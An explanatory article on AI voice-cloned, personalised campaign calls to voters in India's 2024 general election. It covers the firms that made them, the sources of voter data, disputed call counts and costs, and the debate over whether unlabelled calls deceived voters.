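# AI voice-cloned personalised calls to voters in India's 2024 general election

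## How the calls were made and who made them

During India's general election of April to June 2024, campaigns telephoned voters with AI copies of politicians' voices, and many of the calls greeted the voter by name. The campaigns used voice clones, which are computer models built from recordings of a person that can speak any text in that person's voice. Most were authorised clones, meaning that the politician had agreed to the copying or, if the politician was dead, a party that claimed to speak for them had. Most of the calls were personalised calls, in which software generated the message beforehand with the recipient's name or other details in it, and the voter could only listen or hang up. At least one firm also tried interactive calls on real voters, in which software listens to the person who picks up and composes a spoken reply.

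The election filled the 543 elected seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, as scheduled in the Election Commission of India's press note *India set to celebrate world's biggest festival of democracy* (2024). Newslaundry's *Lok Sabha polls seven phases started from April 19* (2024) put the electorate at 968.8 million, an average of nearly 1.8 million voters a seat. *Generative AI and its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) puts the largest constituency, Malkajgiri, at almost 3.8 million. A candidate who met a thousand voters a day would need almost five years to meet everyone in an average seat. The country also has 22 official languages and thousands of dialects.

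Parties had long used the telephone to close that gap. They sent out robocalls, which are automatically dialled calls that play a recorded or generated message. Analytics India Magazine's *Shahrukh Khan, Deepfake and Political Campaigns* gives the Aam Aadmi Party's outreach in Punjab as a case where robocalls caught voters' interest. Volunteers for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, also rang individual voters to remind them of the party's achievements, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The 2024 Indian Elections*. Calls in a politician's voice that greeted the voter by name were much newer in 2024.

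### The precedents of 2020 and 2023

Accounts of the calls usually start with a 44-second video from the Delhi state election of 2020, in which the BJP politician Manoj Tiwari attacks the opposition in English and Haryanvi, neither of which he speaks. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024), by Nilesh Christopher and Varsha Bansal, is the most detailed account of the calling business. It reports that the political consultant Sagar Vishnoi had the clips made with lip-sync dubbing, which alters the mouth in existing footage to match new audio, and that the video went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI. The Secretariat's *In Elections 2024, Don't Believe Everything You See ... It's AI, Stupid!* describes the same video as a clone of Tiwari's voice. The lip-sync account is more specific, and if it is right, the video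 resembled the later calls more in purpose than in technique.

Voice clones were used to address individual voters in the state elections of late 2023. In Rajasthan, voters received WhatsApp audio messages that greeted them by name in the voice of the Congress party leader Ashok Gehlot. South China Morning Post's *India’s politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections* credits the messages to a firm called The Indian Deepfaker. Another company, iToConnect, told WIRED that it had delivered Telugu-language telephone calls for 15 politicians in that year's state elections, including a sitting chief minister. These calls were probably made in Telangana, the Telugu-speaking state that voted in 2023. They lasted 30 seconds and went out over the two weeks before polling. Some asked for a vote, while others carried festival or birthday greetings.

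Sources use the word "deepfake" differently. WIRED applies it to authorised clones. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 37 participants in India, reserves it for portrayals that are both derogatory and covert, and calls authorised ones "auth fakes". The founder of The Indian Deepfaker twice told The Secretariat that the firm does not make deepfakes for political clients, which makes sense only under the narrower definition.

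### Making a personalised call

That founder is Divyendra Singh Jadoun, and the first step is best seen in a session Jadoun ran in April 2024 in Ajmer, a city in Rajasthan, to record Shakti Singh Rathore, a local BJP politician who was not standing for election that year. WIRED's reporters watched Rathore greet the audience in Hindi in front of a green screen before Jadoun stopped the take because Rathore was moving too much. Jadoun was collecting video as well as sound, and movement would spoil the video model. Rathore was to talk about election issues for 15 minutes, prompted by Jadoun's questions, but the content hardly mattered because the firm needed only a sample of the voice. The plan was to reach 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer, though Dhanuraj and colleagues give the audience as 1.2 million.

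When a politician was too busy, too eminent or dead, the makers cloned the voice from old recordings. A campaign in one state used speeches available online to clone Modi's voice for calls endorsing a local candidate. The firm Muonium trained a voice model of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, on his speeches from the 1990s, according to the newsletter item *Deepfakes Become Politics as Usual*. His cloned voice appeared in videos, but this kind of model can work equally well for phone calls.

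Cloning a voice was cheap by then. Jadoun told Karen Rebelo of the fact-checking organisation BOOM that websites would clone ten voices for under five dollars, with no coding (Rebelo (2024), in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*). People with some technical skill could instead download an open-source model and run it privately. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they did this to avoid vendors' restrictions. Indian languages were harder to clone than English. The Secretariat reports that the company ElevenLabs could clone a voice in English in three seconds but that Telugu or Tamil took much longer. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a deepfake detector, told Rebelo that good models for Hindi and other Indian languages needed investment and dedicated teams that few could afford. For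 most politicians, including Rathore, it is not known which software cloned their voice.

The next steps are inferred from the finished calls. Somebody must write a script with a gap for the voter's name, then merge it with a contact list so that each telephone number gets its own text. The voice clone then turns the text into audio. The firm could generate the whole message afresh for every voter, or it could generate the common part once and each first name once, then splice them together. A million 30-second messages come to more than 8,000 hours of audio if each is generated in full, whereas splicing needs one recording of the message and about a second of audio for each distinct name. The companies' public statements in WIRED, The Secretariat and Outlook India's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections* don't establish which method they used. Splicing would be cheaper, but it would limit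 the personal part of the call to a name.

The dialling is better documented. Christopher and Bansal describe most of the calls as one-way blasts. One of their sources for the number of calls was among India's largest business messaging operators, which normally carry messages from companies to their customers. Sumit Savara, a consultant who had offered the service to a party in Rajasthan, quoted Outlook India a rate for batches of 10,000 calls, so buyers could evidently order them in bulk like other robocalls.

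### Where the names and numbers came from

Personalised calls require a list of voters' names and telephone numbers, which AI companies cannot generate. Part of how the BJP gets such a list is an app called SARAL, short for Sangathan Reporting and Analysis (*sangathan* means organisation), which Rathore showed WIRED's reporters after the recording session. The app came from Jarvis Consulting, a Mumbai firm whose director, Diggaj Mogra, also oversees the party's 20,000 call-centre operators. Party workers use SARAL to report whom they have visited and what they learned, and a leaderboard ranks them by their activity. Rathore was twelfth in the region that April and wanted to be first in Rajasthan.

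Rathore gave a fuller demonstration to The New York Times, whose report The Star ran as *Free food Modi makes sure every Indian knows whom to thank* (2024). The constituency around the town of Pushkar has 241 polling stations, or "booths". For a booth under Rathore's supervision, the app listed the *labharthis*, people who had received government welfare benefits. One man had been given a cooking-gas cylinder, and his entry included an address, postal code and phone number. Another had received cash under a programme for farmers. A booth covers only 700 or 800 people, according to a former BJP consultant in Rest of World's *The Data Collection App at the Heart of the BJP’s Indian Election* (2024), so a list like this comes close to a record of each household's address and benefits.

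How the records got into the app is disputed. Some came from residents themselves. Rest of World found volunteers going from house to house to register people, using a form that asked for a mobile number, address, age, religion, caste, profession and voter identity number. One volunteer near Mumbai had orders to visit 600 houses and sign up 600 people. The source of the welfare lists is less clear. Rathore told WIRED that they came "from the party". A BJP official in Uttar Pradesh told the Times that he did not know exactly how the information reached the app, and other local workers assumed that the government had supplied it because it was so accurate. Amit Malviya, the party's head of information technology, said the party had gathered its 30 terabytes by hand over ten elections. The workers were guessing, and Malviya had an obvious interest in the answer, so neither account is strong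 evidence without documents.

A government office combined welfare beneficiary records with automated calling weeks before the vote. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, analysed an official reply to a right-to-information request about Viksit Bharat Sampark, an outreach campaign that sent WhatsApp users a letter from the prime minister in March 2024. The campaign also used manual calls and "AI bot calls", and it relied on databases of welfare beneficiaries and the telecom regulator's database of mobile subscribers. This was official outreach, and the bot calls may not have used cloned voices.

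Rathore had the SARAL app, was having a clone made, and was using AI calls to meet the app's targets. Phone numbers from SARAL may have been used for calls with Jadoun's clones, but this is a guess, because neither WIRED nor The Star traces a number from the app to a dialling system. The app's list would be a natural source, and Rathore hoped the calls would address the issues that mattered most to each voter, which would require more information than a name.

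SARAL also cannot explain the other parties' calls. A more likely source is the trade in voter data described in The Wire's *Booth management apps used by different parties have a common data source*. The Wire took apart a set of campaign apps with about ten brand names and found that they all drew on one server. More than 4,000 candidates had used the apps in various elections. In Hyderabad in 2024, the BJP candidate and the All India Majlis-e-Ittehadul Muslimeen candidate had bought the same app from different salespeople and received the same voters' phone numbers. A developer said the team had extracted the data from the electoral rolls on the Election Commission's website, but those rolls contain no phone numbers, and the developer could not say where the numbers came from.

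### Calls that answer back

An interactive call uses three programs in sequence. The first transcribes what the voter says. The second, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, drafts a reply from the transcript; Jadoun's team used a model from the French company Mistral. The third speaks the reply in the cloned voice. Each stage adds delay, and errors in the transcript carry over into the reply.

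Jadoun demonstrated the system to WIRED's reporters a few hours after recording Rathore, and it mostly failed. Its replies came late, with English-sounding pronunciation and some invented content. At one point it repeated a single phrase whatever the question, and at another it opened in English with the words "Rathore's AI avatar". Jadoun said that in trials on real voters the model had made things up in some calls, and that in one the voice was so loud "it felt like someone was screaming". An 18-year-old at the studio was still training the Mistral model to be polite. Other companies, including ones with far larger contracts, told WIRED that interactive calls were too unreliable to risk using for a prominent politician.

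Before polling began, however, The Secretariat presented Jadoun's two-way call as a working product that answered the voter in real time. The firm would also record the calls, transcribe them and search the transcripts for local grievances. Vishnoi, by then Jadoun's partner, said the firm could survey a million people in a day. On 24 May, Shukla (2024) wrote in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* that voters were now receiving calls from supposed local representatives about the main problems in their area. Jadoun told Shukla that these were "two-way conversational agents" and far more dangerous than deepfakes.

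WIRED's account deserves more weight because its reporters watched the system run and heard its maker admit to the failed trials, while the example in Shukla's article is a sample that Jadoun's firm provided. Outlook India, which also interviewed Jadoun, reported that voters could not yet hold a two-way conversation with a cloned leader and that the system had run only as a test in a small block of Rajasthan. Jadoun did claim to have cut the delay before a reply to about 300 milliseconds. Mogra, a likely customer, wanted automated voices to take over the BJP's routine calls to its own workers, such as asking whether the posters had arrived, but complained that vendors delivered much less than they promised. Christopher later told New Lines Magazine, for *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*, that 2024 had been "the year of AI experiments". That seems right for interactive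 calls, but the personalised calls were already a business.

### The companies and their clients

Jadoun's firm, formally named Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, grew out of an Instagram account called The Indian Deepfaker. Jadoun was 31 at the time of the 2024 election and had previously been a politician. In 2015 he won a student election in Ajmer for the youth wing of Congress, and he later became its state general secretary in Rajasthan. He left politics and took up face-swapping software during the Covid lockdowns, putting actors from one film or series into another, and then began to get commissions. Vishnoi found the account in 2022, and the two began working together in April 2023. A year later Polymath had nine people working from the ground floor of Jadoun's house.

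The clients came from different parties, including the BJP (Rathore) and Congress (Gehlot). Hours after Rathore's session, a young Congress politician, Manoj Bhagat, arrived to record his voice and image for festival greetings. Polymath also made clones of Prem Singh Tamang, the chief minister of Sikkim, and Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, who died in 2009. The Reddy clone was meant to endorse his son, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. Some of the work didn't involve phone calls. New Lines Magazine reports that Tamang's campaign workers went door to door with a QR code that voters could scan to hear his message. Polymath also wrote campaign songs.

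iToConnect worked in the two Telugu-speaking states, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, and on the companies' own figures it was much the larger caller. Its executive Abhishek Pasupulety explained its clients' reasoning to WIRED: voters want the candidate to come to them, and a call is the next best thing when the candidate cannot. WIRED does not name the parties that hired it in 2024. IndiaSpeaks Research Lab, from Madurai in Tamil Nadu, put out calls in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister who died in 2016, to endorse a candidate. Her party had given permission and her family had not, which is about as far as the word "authorised" will stretch. The lab's chief executive, Sasidharan Ayyavu, told Outlook India that its automated calls had also done well in northern states.

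Jadoun's own account of his political work is somewhat inconsistent. In November 2023 a sexualised fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, and some of Jadoun's followers suspected him of making it. WIRED reported that he then stopped making deepfakes for fun and "doubled down on politics". Jadoun told Daepp and colleagues that political clients were just starting to approach him then and that he had not wanted to take any. These accounts could both be true, since he had a growing staff to pay. He signed an ethics pledge with two other AI firms, and he says he regularly turned down requests to make fakes of clients' opponents.

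On 30 May, two days before the final day of voting, Rebelo reported that Jadoun said he had taken no new political projects since the second phase because of ethical concerns about what parties were asking for. That phase was on 26 April, according to Outlook India's *From Registered Voters And Gender Ratio To Polling Booths And Officials*, so if his account is right, India's best-known maker of political voice clones took no new political work during the last five of the seven phases. Jadoun did not think this made much difference to the parties, which could produce the unethical material themselves or find someone else to do it.

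## How many calls there were, according to the companies

There seems to be no official count of cloned-voice calls. The published figures come from companies that made or carried the calls, and nearly all of them originate in one May 2024 WIRED article. The exception is a forecast that Jadoun's firm gave The Secretariat before voting began.

| Calls | Who gave the figure | Period | Place | What it covers |
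|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | An unnamed business messaging operator, to WIRED | The two months before 19 April 2024 | India | Cloned-voice calls |
| 25 million | iToConnect, to WIRED | The two weeks before the general election | Telangana and Andhra Pradesh | Personalised calls |
| 20 million | iToConnect, to WIRED | The two weeks before polling in 2023 | Probably Telangana | Telugu-language calls for 15 politicians |
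| 250,000 | WIRED, on IndiaSpeaks Research Lab | 2024, no dates | Tamil Nadu | Personalised calls in a former chief minister's voice |
| "Hundreds of thousands" | WIRED, no company named | 2024, no dates | An unnamed state | Calls in Modi's voice for a local candidate |
| 1 million to 10 million | Jadoun's firm, to The Secretariat | Just before 19 April 2024 | Not stated | A forecast of the firm's own calls |

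The 2024 figures can't be reliably added together or used to show that iToConnect's 25 million were half of the operator's 50 million, because it is unclear whether they cover the same period. Voting began nationally on 19 April, but Telangana and Andhra Pradesh voted on 13 May. If iToConnect meant the two weeks before 13 May, its calls began around the end of April, after the operator's two-month period had ended. This reading is more likely, because iToConnect's 2023 calls also went out just before the state voted. WIRED's wording could also mean the two weeks before 19 April, in which case iToConnect may have made up to half of the country's calls in two states with 42 of the 543 seats.

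Even with the later dates, 75 million would not be a reliable total. WIRED doesn't say whether the operator was reporting only its own traffic or estimating the whole industry's. The smaller figures have no dates, so it's unclear whether the 50 million includes those calls.

It is also unclear what the companies meant by a call. A dialling system can log how many numbers it rang, how many people answered and how long each stayed on the line, but none of the companies gave WIRED an answer rate. The Secretariat says most people recognise an automated call and hang up within two or three seconds. If, for illustration, half of the 50 million calls went unanswered and half of the people who picked up hung up at once, voters would have listened to 12.5 million messages.

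The number of people reached is probably even smaller, because campaigns could ring the same voter more than once. In 2023, iToConnect's 20 million calls for 15 politicians averaged 1.3 million per politician, but a state assembly seat in Telangana has only about 270,000 voters. Either the firm rang the same people several times, or most of the calls used the chief minister's voice and went to the whole state.

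The volumes are technically plausible. Making 25 million calls over 14 days means 1.8 million a day. If each call lasted 30 seconds, as in 2023, and dialling ran twelve hours a day, about 1,200 calls would be in progress at any moment, or perhaps twice that with ringing time. A large bulk-calling business could probably manage this. The daily rate was far higher than the 100,000 bot calls a day, mainly to party workers, that Mogra hoped the BJP would reach in state elections later that year. In FairPlanet's *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*, Jadoun says the firm once sent personalised messages to a million party workers within hours.

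### How the 50 million figure spread

The operator's figure of 50 million calls works out at about five for every 100 eligible voters. Later writers often repeated it without mentioning the operator. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, quoted WIRED's sentence but stopped just before the words that identify the source. In September, GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, stated the figure as fact. Outlook's *Manufacturing Reality* left out both the operator and the two-month period. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote more cautiously in *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (DiResta, 2026) that the calls "reportedly" went out, but she did not say who had reported them.

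All of these are the same claim, so the repetition adds no evidence. The operator carries calls in bulk, so it was well placed to count them, but it was less able to tell which ones used a cloned voice. Unless it generated the audio itself, it probably depended on its customers for that information. WIRED did not name the operator, so nobody else can ask it how it arrived at the number.

iToConnect's figure comes from a company that WIRED does name, and it is of a similar size. Together the two make it reasonable to believe that companies dialled tens of millions of cloned-voice calls, but they don't support a more exact number.

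### What a call cost

Pasupulety, the iToConnect executive, told WIRED that a call from a human in a call centre costs about 4 rupees, eight times as much as an AI call. An AI call therefore costs about 0.5 rupees, and fifty million would cost 25 million rupees, or $300,000 at WIRED's exchange rate of about 83 rupees to the dollar. A candidate could call every voter in an average Lok Sabha seat once for about $11,000. Ordinary robocalls, which don't use voters' names, cost even less.

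Other sellers quoted higher prices. Savara told Outlook India that his rate was about two rupees per personalised call in a batch of 10,000. The Secretariat reports that Jadoun's firm charged two rupees per call per minute. iToConnect's figure may be lower because the firm dealt in millions of calls, or because Pasupulety was giving its own cost instead of its price. At two rupees each, 50 million calls would cost $1.2 million.

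*Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th General Elections* (Majumdar, 2024) reports a much larger saving, with AI calls cutting expenditure "by up to 50 times". If a call by a human costs 4 rupees, a fiftyfold cut would bring the cost to 0.08 rupees, far below any price a seller quoted. Majumdar names no source for the fiftyfold figure.

### The size of the market

WIRED describes authorised deepfakes in India as a $60 million business opportunity, though that figure is doubtful. The 50 million calls would account for 0.5% of it at iToConnect's rate and 2% at Jadoun's. The market also includes videos, songs, digital avatars and calls made after voting began, so these small shares are consistent with WIRED's figure.

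WIRED gives no source for the $60 million figure. Some weeks earlier, on 27 April, the columnist Kalyani Shankar had written that the election would probably generate a market worth 5 billion rupees ($60 million) (Shankar (2024), in *Role of AI in Lok Sabha elections*). Her column also gives no source, and it doesn't define the market. The sum is a round 500 crore in Indian units (a crore is ten million), so the estimate was probably made in rupees and then converted to dollars. Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025) presents what WIRED called a business opportunity as the value of India's whole deepfake industry.

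The other common estimate, $50 million, is easier to trace. It began as an upper limit on possible spending and was later repeated as an estimate of money spent, while the description of what the money bought changed twice. Outlook's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* credits the figure to Rest of World, which had reported that parties "may be spending up to" that much on AI-generated content. By 24 May Shukla was giving it as "over $50 million", without a source. Shukla and the security researcher Bruce Schneier then wrote that parties had spent an estimated $50 million on authorised content, in an essay BOOM published as *India's Use of AI in Elections Offers Insights for Global Democracies*. A policy paper on the website of DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, cites that essay but includes deepfakes of Bollywood celebrities in the $50 million. At least two of those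 celebrities went to the police about such videos, so the videos can't be counted as authorised content.

People inside the business gave much lower figures. Vishnoi, Jadoun's partner, told The Secretariat that all parties together would spend 400 to 500 million rupees on AI, or about $5 million to $6 million. Venugopal Ganganna, who runs the marketing agency Langoor, estimated 800 million to 1 billion rupees, or about $10 million to $12 million, according to Laha Roy (2024), in *LS Elections 2024*. Ganganna's estimate includes opinion research and media planning as well as deepfakes, yet it is at most a fifth of WIRED's. Sellers have more reason to exaggerate their market than to understate it, which is a reason to favour the lower estimates.

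### What Jadoun earned, and the Rathore contract

Jadoun's income also fits a small market better than a large one. When WIRED went to press, his firm had delivered five AI campaigns for a total of $55,000, less than a thousandth of $60 million. It charged 125,000 rupees ($1,500) for a digital avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for an audio clone. Laha Roy gathered somewhat higher prices from agencies, 100,000 to 200,000 rupees for an avatar and close to 100,000 for a voice clone. But Jadoun's firm was small, and WIRED also spoke to companies with million-dollar projects.

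*AI Startups Earning Crores Producing Lok Sabha 2024 Election Content* (Ather, 2024) summarises a report by the journalist Fahad Shah in which Jadoun expected to earn $241,000 from the election. Ten million one-minute calls at two rupees each would bring in almost exactly that amount, and ten million was the top of the firm's forecast range. The match may be a coincidence. But $55,000 would pay for only about 2.3 million such calls, even if the firm had sold nothing else, so the firm had almost certainly not reached the top of its forecast by then.

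Rathore's contract is the only one with both a price and an audience size. The New York Times reported that he was spending about $24,000 to reach 1.2 million people, while WIRED put the audience at 300,000. That sum is about two million rupees. For 1.2 million people, it comes to 1.7 rupees each, close to the going rate for a single call. For 300,000, it comes to 6.7 rupees each, which is too much for one call but could also cover video. Agencies told Laha Roy that a package of content and distribution for 400,000 people cost 3.2 to 4.7 million rupees, or 8 to 12 rupees a person.

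The price therefore doesn't show which figure is right. WIRED's 300,000 is more believable as a count of people, because 1.2 million would be two-thirds of the voters in an average seat, which is a lot for a local politician who wasn't standing. Both figures could also be right, since 300,000 people called four times each would receive 1.2 million calls. But both describe a plan, and it is not known how many calls Rathore's clone made.

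### Which records could check the figures

Nearly everyone who supplied a number had a commercial interest in a high one, because it suggests to hesitant politicians that their rivals are already using the service. Savara was pitching AI services to candidates and other consultants, and Polymath was looking for work in foreign elections. The anonymously quoted operator gained no publicity, but it presumably also profited from demand for calls. When The Secretariat asked Jadoun to name his clients, who could have confirmed or denied the numbers, he cited non-disclosure agreements.

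No operator appears to have released its call logs, invoices or audio files. The logs would be the best check on the companies' figures, because they should show when each call was made, whether anybody answered and how long it lasted. Matching telephone numbers in the logs would show how many voters got repeated calls, and the invoices or audio files could help distinguish cloned voices from ordinary recordings.

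The public spending returns that parties file with the Election Commission are too coarse to help much. The Association for Democratic Reforms' *Analysis of Funds Collected and Expenditure Incurred by Political Parties* (2025) covers the returns of 32 parties and lists no heading for voice calls. The closest headings are media advertising, at 14.6 billion rupees, and "virtual campaign" through social media, apps and other means, at 1.3 billion. The returns of another 21 parties were missing from the Commission's website. The available returns cover only 16 March to 6 June, which leaves out nearly half of the operator's two months.

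The BJP's return groups phone calls with advertisements, social media and text messages in a single category, on which the party spent 6.1 billion rupees, according to Scroll's *BJP says it spent Rs 1,737.68 crore on 2024 Lok Sabha elections* (2025). If the BJP had bought all 50 million calls at half a rupee each, they would make up 0.4% of that sum, too little to stand out in the total. ThePrint's *BJP spent Rs 1,737 crore on 2024 Lok Sabha polls* (2025) reports payments of 1.57 billion rupees to Google and 246 million to Facebook, which suggests that the full return names at least some suppliers. It mentions no payment to a voice-cloning or calling company. The Congress party's 4.1 billion rupees of media advertising includes bulk text messages, but ThePrint gives no figure for calls.

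The returns are slightly more useful for testing the market estimates. The estimate of five billion rupees ($60 million) is almost four times what the 32 parties declared for virtual campaigning and about 15% of their total declared spending of 33.5 billion rupees. Vishnoi's estimate of 400 to 500 million rupees is a little over 1% of that total, in line with his statement that AI took 1 to 2% of campaign budgets.

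This comparison assumes that the parties declared roughly all their spending, but they may have declared far less. Shukla cites a forecast by the Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, that spending on the election would reach $16 billion, about 40 times what the 32 parties declared. The declared total is also uncertain. The Wire's *BJP Spent Over 45% of Total Campaign Expenditure of 22 Parties* reports a study that put it at 38.6 billion rupees for only 22 parties.

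The separate accounts that candidates file may be the most promising place to look for payments to the calling companies, but nobody seems to have searched them. A candidate who rang 300,000 voters at two rupees a call would have spent about 600,000 rupees, enough to stand out in one person's accounts.

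## What voters knew and whether the calls changed votes

The most direct account of who voters thought was calling them comes from iToConnect and concerns the 2023 state elections. After the firm's calls went out, voters turned up at party offices, delighted that the candidate had rung and used their names. WIRED reports that they didn't know they had heard an AI. Some party workers were also confused and rang the firm to find out what was happening.

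The story probably came from iToConnect's Pasupulety, who had a service to sell and presented the story as a success. It covers only the people who went to a party office, and nobody counted them. Still, it's one of the few accounts of how voters reacted.

Jadoun describes a more open practice. He told Anjana Pasricha of Voice of America that he labels his videos "A.I. generated" and that his chatbots say their voices are artificial (Pasricha (2024), in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*). He had also signed an ethics pledge. WIRED describes it as a promise not to use AI for "nefarious ends", which would not by itself require a label. According to Daepp and colleagues, the signatories also promised to be transparent about using AI, and Jadoun decided to put a visible watermark on his work.

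None of these statements clearly covers an ordinary personalised call. Nobody can see a watermark over the telephone, and "chatbots" presumably means the interactive calls, which were still unreliable. When Outlook India asked about cloned-voice calls, Jadoun said the only safeguard was an opening message saying that the call was AI-generated. He didn't say that his firm's calls had one. The reporter doubted that such a message would help rural voters who had never heard of voice cloning. The language of the message matters too, and the avatar that Jadoun demonstrated to WIRED had introduced itself in English.

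There is evidence that one of Jadoun's clients, Rathore, did not tell voters that AI was used. Dhanuraj and colleagues list Rathore's personalised videos and calls in a table of cases and mark them "No AI disclaimer". The same table records a disclaimer on two Aam Aadmi Party messages in the cloned voice of the party's jailed leader, Arvind Kejriwal, so at least one party found labelling practical. The table doesn't show how the researchers checked Rathore's calls. They worked from published sources and interviews, and may have marked the calls this way because no source mentioned a label.

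Without a label, many voters would have struggled to tell that a call used a cloned voice. In Barrington (2024), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners took a clone and the original for the same person in about four cases out of five, and they recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about three out of five. Those figures don't apply directly to India. A poor clone in Telugu would be easier to catch than a good one in English, but a telephone line hides flaws, and voters outside an experiment have no reason to listen for them.

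### Consent from the politician and knowledge for the voter

A voice clone can mislead voters even when the politician has authorised it. Vijay Vasanth, a Congress politician in Kanyakumari, at the southern tip of India, had his face and voice used in AI video calls made by his own team. WIRED reports that the team used the calls in places he couldn't visit, to make it look as if he was speaking live.

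The calls in the voice of the late J. Jayalalithaa had permission from her party, the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam, but not from her family. Jayalalithaa could not consent, and she could hardly have had a view on a candidate in 2024. The endorsement was the party's, and the party stood to gain from the calls it had permitted. It also posted a minute-long message made with AI on its official account on 24 February.

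In *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024), University of British Columbia researchers Nishtha Gupta and Netheena Mathews object to cloning dead politicians because it exploits the likeness of someone who has not consented and may manipulate voters' emotions, though they class the practice as neither clearly beneficial nor clearly harmful. But anyone in Tamil Nadu who knew that Jayalalithaa was dead also knew that a call in her voice was not really from her. Calls in dead politicians' voices, which had the weakest consent, may therefore have fooled fewer people than calls from living candidates who had signed a contract for the clone.

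The calls in Modi's voice are harder to classify because WIRED doesn't report whether Modi or his office approved the endorsements of the local candidate.

### Four kinds of AI portrayal

Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and then sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering. The Indian interviews took place in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai from 3 to 21 June 2024, just after voting ended. The Indian participants included political consultants, influencers and advertisers, whom the study calls "creators", and fact-checkers, journalists and lawyers, whom it calls "defenders".

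| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as rivals' faces swapped into a comic film scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to add a controversial remark |

An unlabelled cloned-voice call for a candidate who agreed to it is an "auth fake". The study's examples include holiday greetings in a candidate's voice. The term is slightly misleading because the table sorts fakes by flattery and concealment, not by consent. If Modi had not approved the calls in his voice, they would be promotional, hidden and unauthorised, and the scheme has no term for that combination.

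*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a survey study of Americans, by contrast counts self-promotional deepfakes as deception, along with those that attack an opponent.

Daepp and colleagues' main finding is that Indian creators wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them. Creators often made the use of AI obvious, because a deceptive fake could lead to a defamation case or lose them future work. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav, for instance, deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon. He said people who liked the message "do not care whether the image is real".

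This finding is convincing for images and memes but doesn't apply well to the calls. A cartoon is visibly artificial, but an unlabelled call in a familiar voice gives no sign that it is. A call can also persuade and deceive at once, since a campaign can persuade a voter by letting them believe that the candidate rang. The legal risk that restrained creators came mostly from the people they portrayed, and people who had ordered clones of themselves had no reason to sue.

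The researchers used snowball sampling, starting with their own contacts and asking participants to suggest others, which tends to keep a sample inside one professional circle. Jadoun was a participant, and so was Nilesh Christopher, who co-wrote the WIRED article, so the study is not fully independent of the press reports. Creators also had an obvious reason to describe their motives favourably. The researchers did not measure what voters believed. They note that most participants were experts or elites and call for research on the people who receive such content.

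### Why counts of deepfakes miss the calls

Several groups counted AI content during the election, and all found little. DGAP's *India*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Dhanuraj and colleagues, reports that a review of 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 found 62 separate AI cases. Mayank Vatsa's deepfake-detection team in Jodhpur had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes, but Vatsa told Rebelo that it processed 800 to 1,000 over three months.

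Other counts suggest the same. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit received hundreds of audio and video files, most of them video, through its WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI content, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). Gupta and Mathews note that only 2% of the stories fact-checkers reviewed for Project Shakti, a Google-backed effort, involved deepfakes or other AI content. They also cite a study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, in which AI content made up 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages, or about 19 messages.

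These numbers are good evidence that there was no flood of fake videos, but poor evidence about calls, which the companies say numbered in the tens of millions. A personalised call goes to one person and leaves nothing online for researchers to search. It would be counted only if the voter suspected the voice, recorded the call and sent the recording to somebody. A voter who was delighted by the call wouldn't do that, and a fact-checker who received the recording might find nothing false in it, since the candidate did want the vote. The Uttar Pradesh study would probably have missed these calls because it looked at viral messages, and a greeting to one named voter is unlikely to go viral.

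Another problem with the news review is that it counts a whole campaign as one case. Dhanuraj and colleagues give Rathore's campaign, with a stated audience of 1.2 million people, one row in their table, the same as a single fake video of a film star. Reporters may also find an authorised call less newsworthy than a fake. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites scholars who argue that reporting on AI in elections favours deepfakes and extreme cases over routine uses. The review's count of 62 cases and the figure of 50 million calls can therefore both be right.

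### Deception or access

The fullest defence of the authorised uses is *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by Vandinika Shukla and Bruce Schneier. They argue that campaigns used AI mainly to connect with voters and that this use was a net gain for democracy. Politicians could address people in languages the politicians didn't speak and reach rural and poor voters they would never have met. They hope the calls could eventually become two-way, with voters telling representatives what they need.

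Shukla and Schneier's best evidence concerns translation. Modi's party used a tool called Bhashini to translate his speeches into Telugu, Tamil, Malayalam and five other languages. At one event Modi told the audience to put on earphones and announced the "new AI technology" himself. The translation widened access and deceived nobody in the hall. The calls are weaker evidence of wider access, because iToConnect's Telugu calls of 2023 were for politicians in a Telugu-speaking state, most of whom presumably needed no translator. Under the heading "Deepfakes without the deception", Shukla and Schneier also describe voters receiving calls that seemed to come from a local leader but were "an AI impersonation". They don't say whether the voters knew.

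Sam Gregory, executive director of the non-profit Witness, told WIRED that "delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception." He concedes that the line between engagement and deception is thin, and thinks it depends on how familiar people are with a technology. Most people who get a letter with their name in it know that a computer filled in the name, but they don't yet expect a computer to do the same in a voice call.

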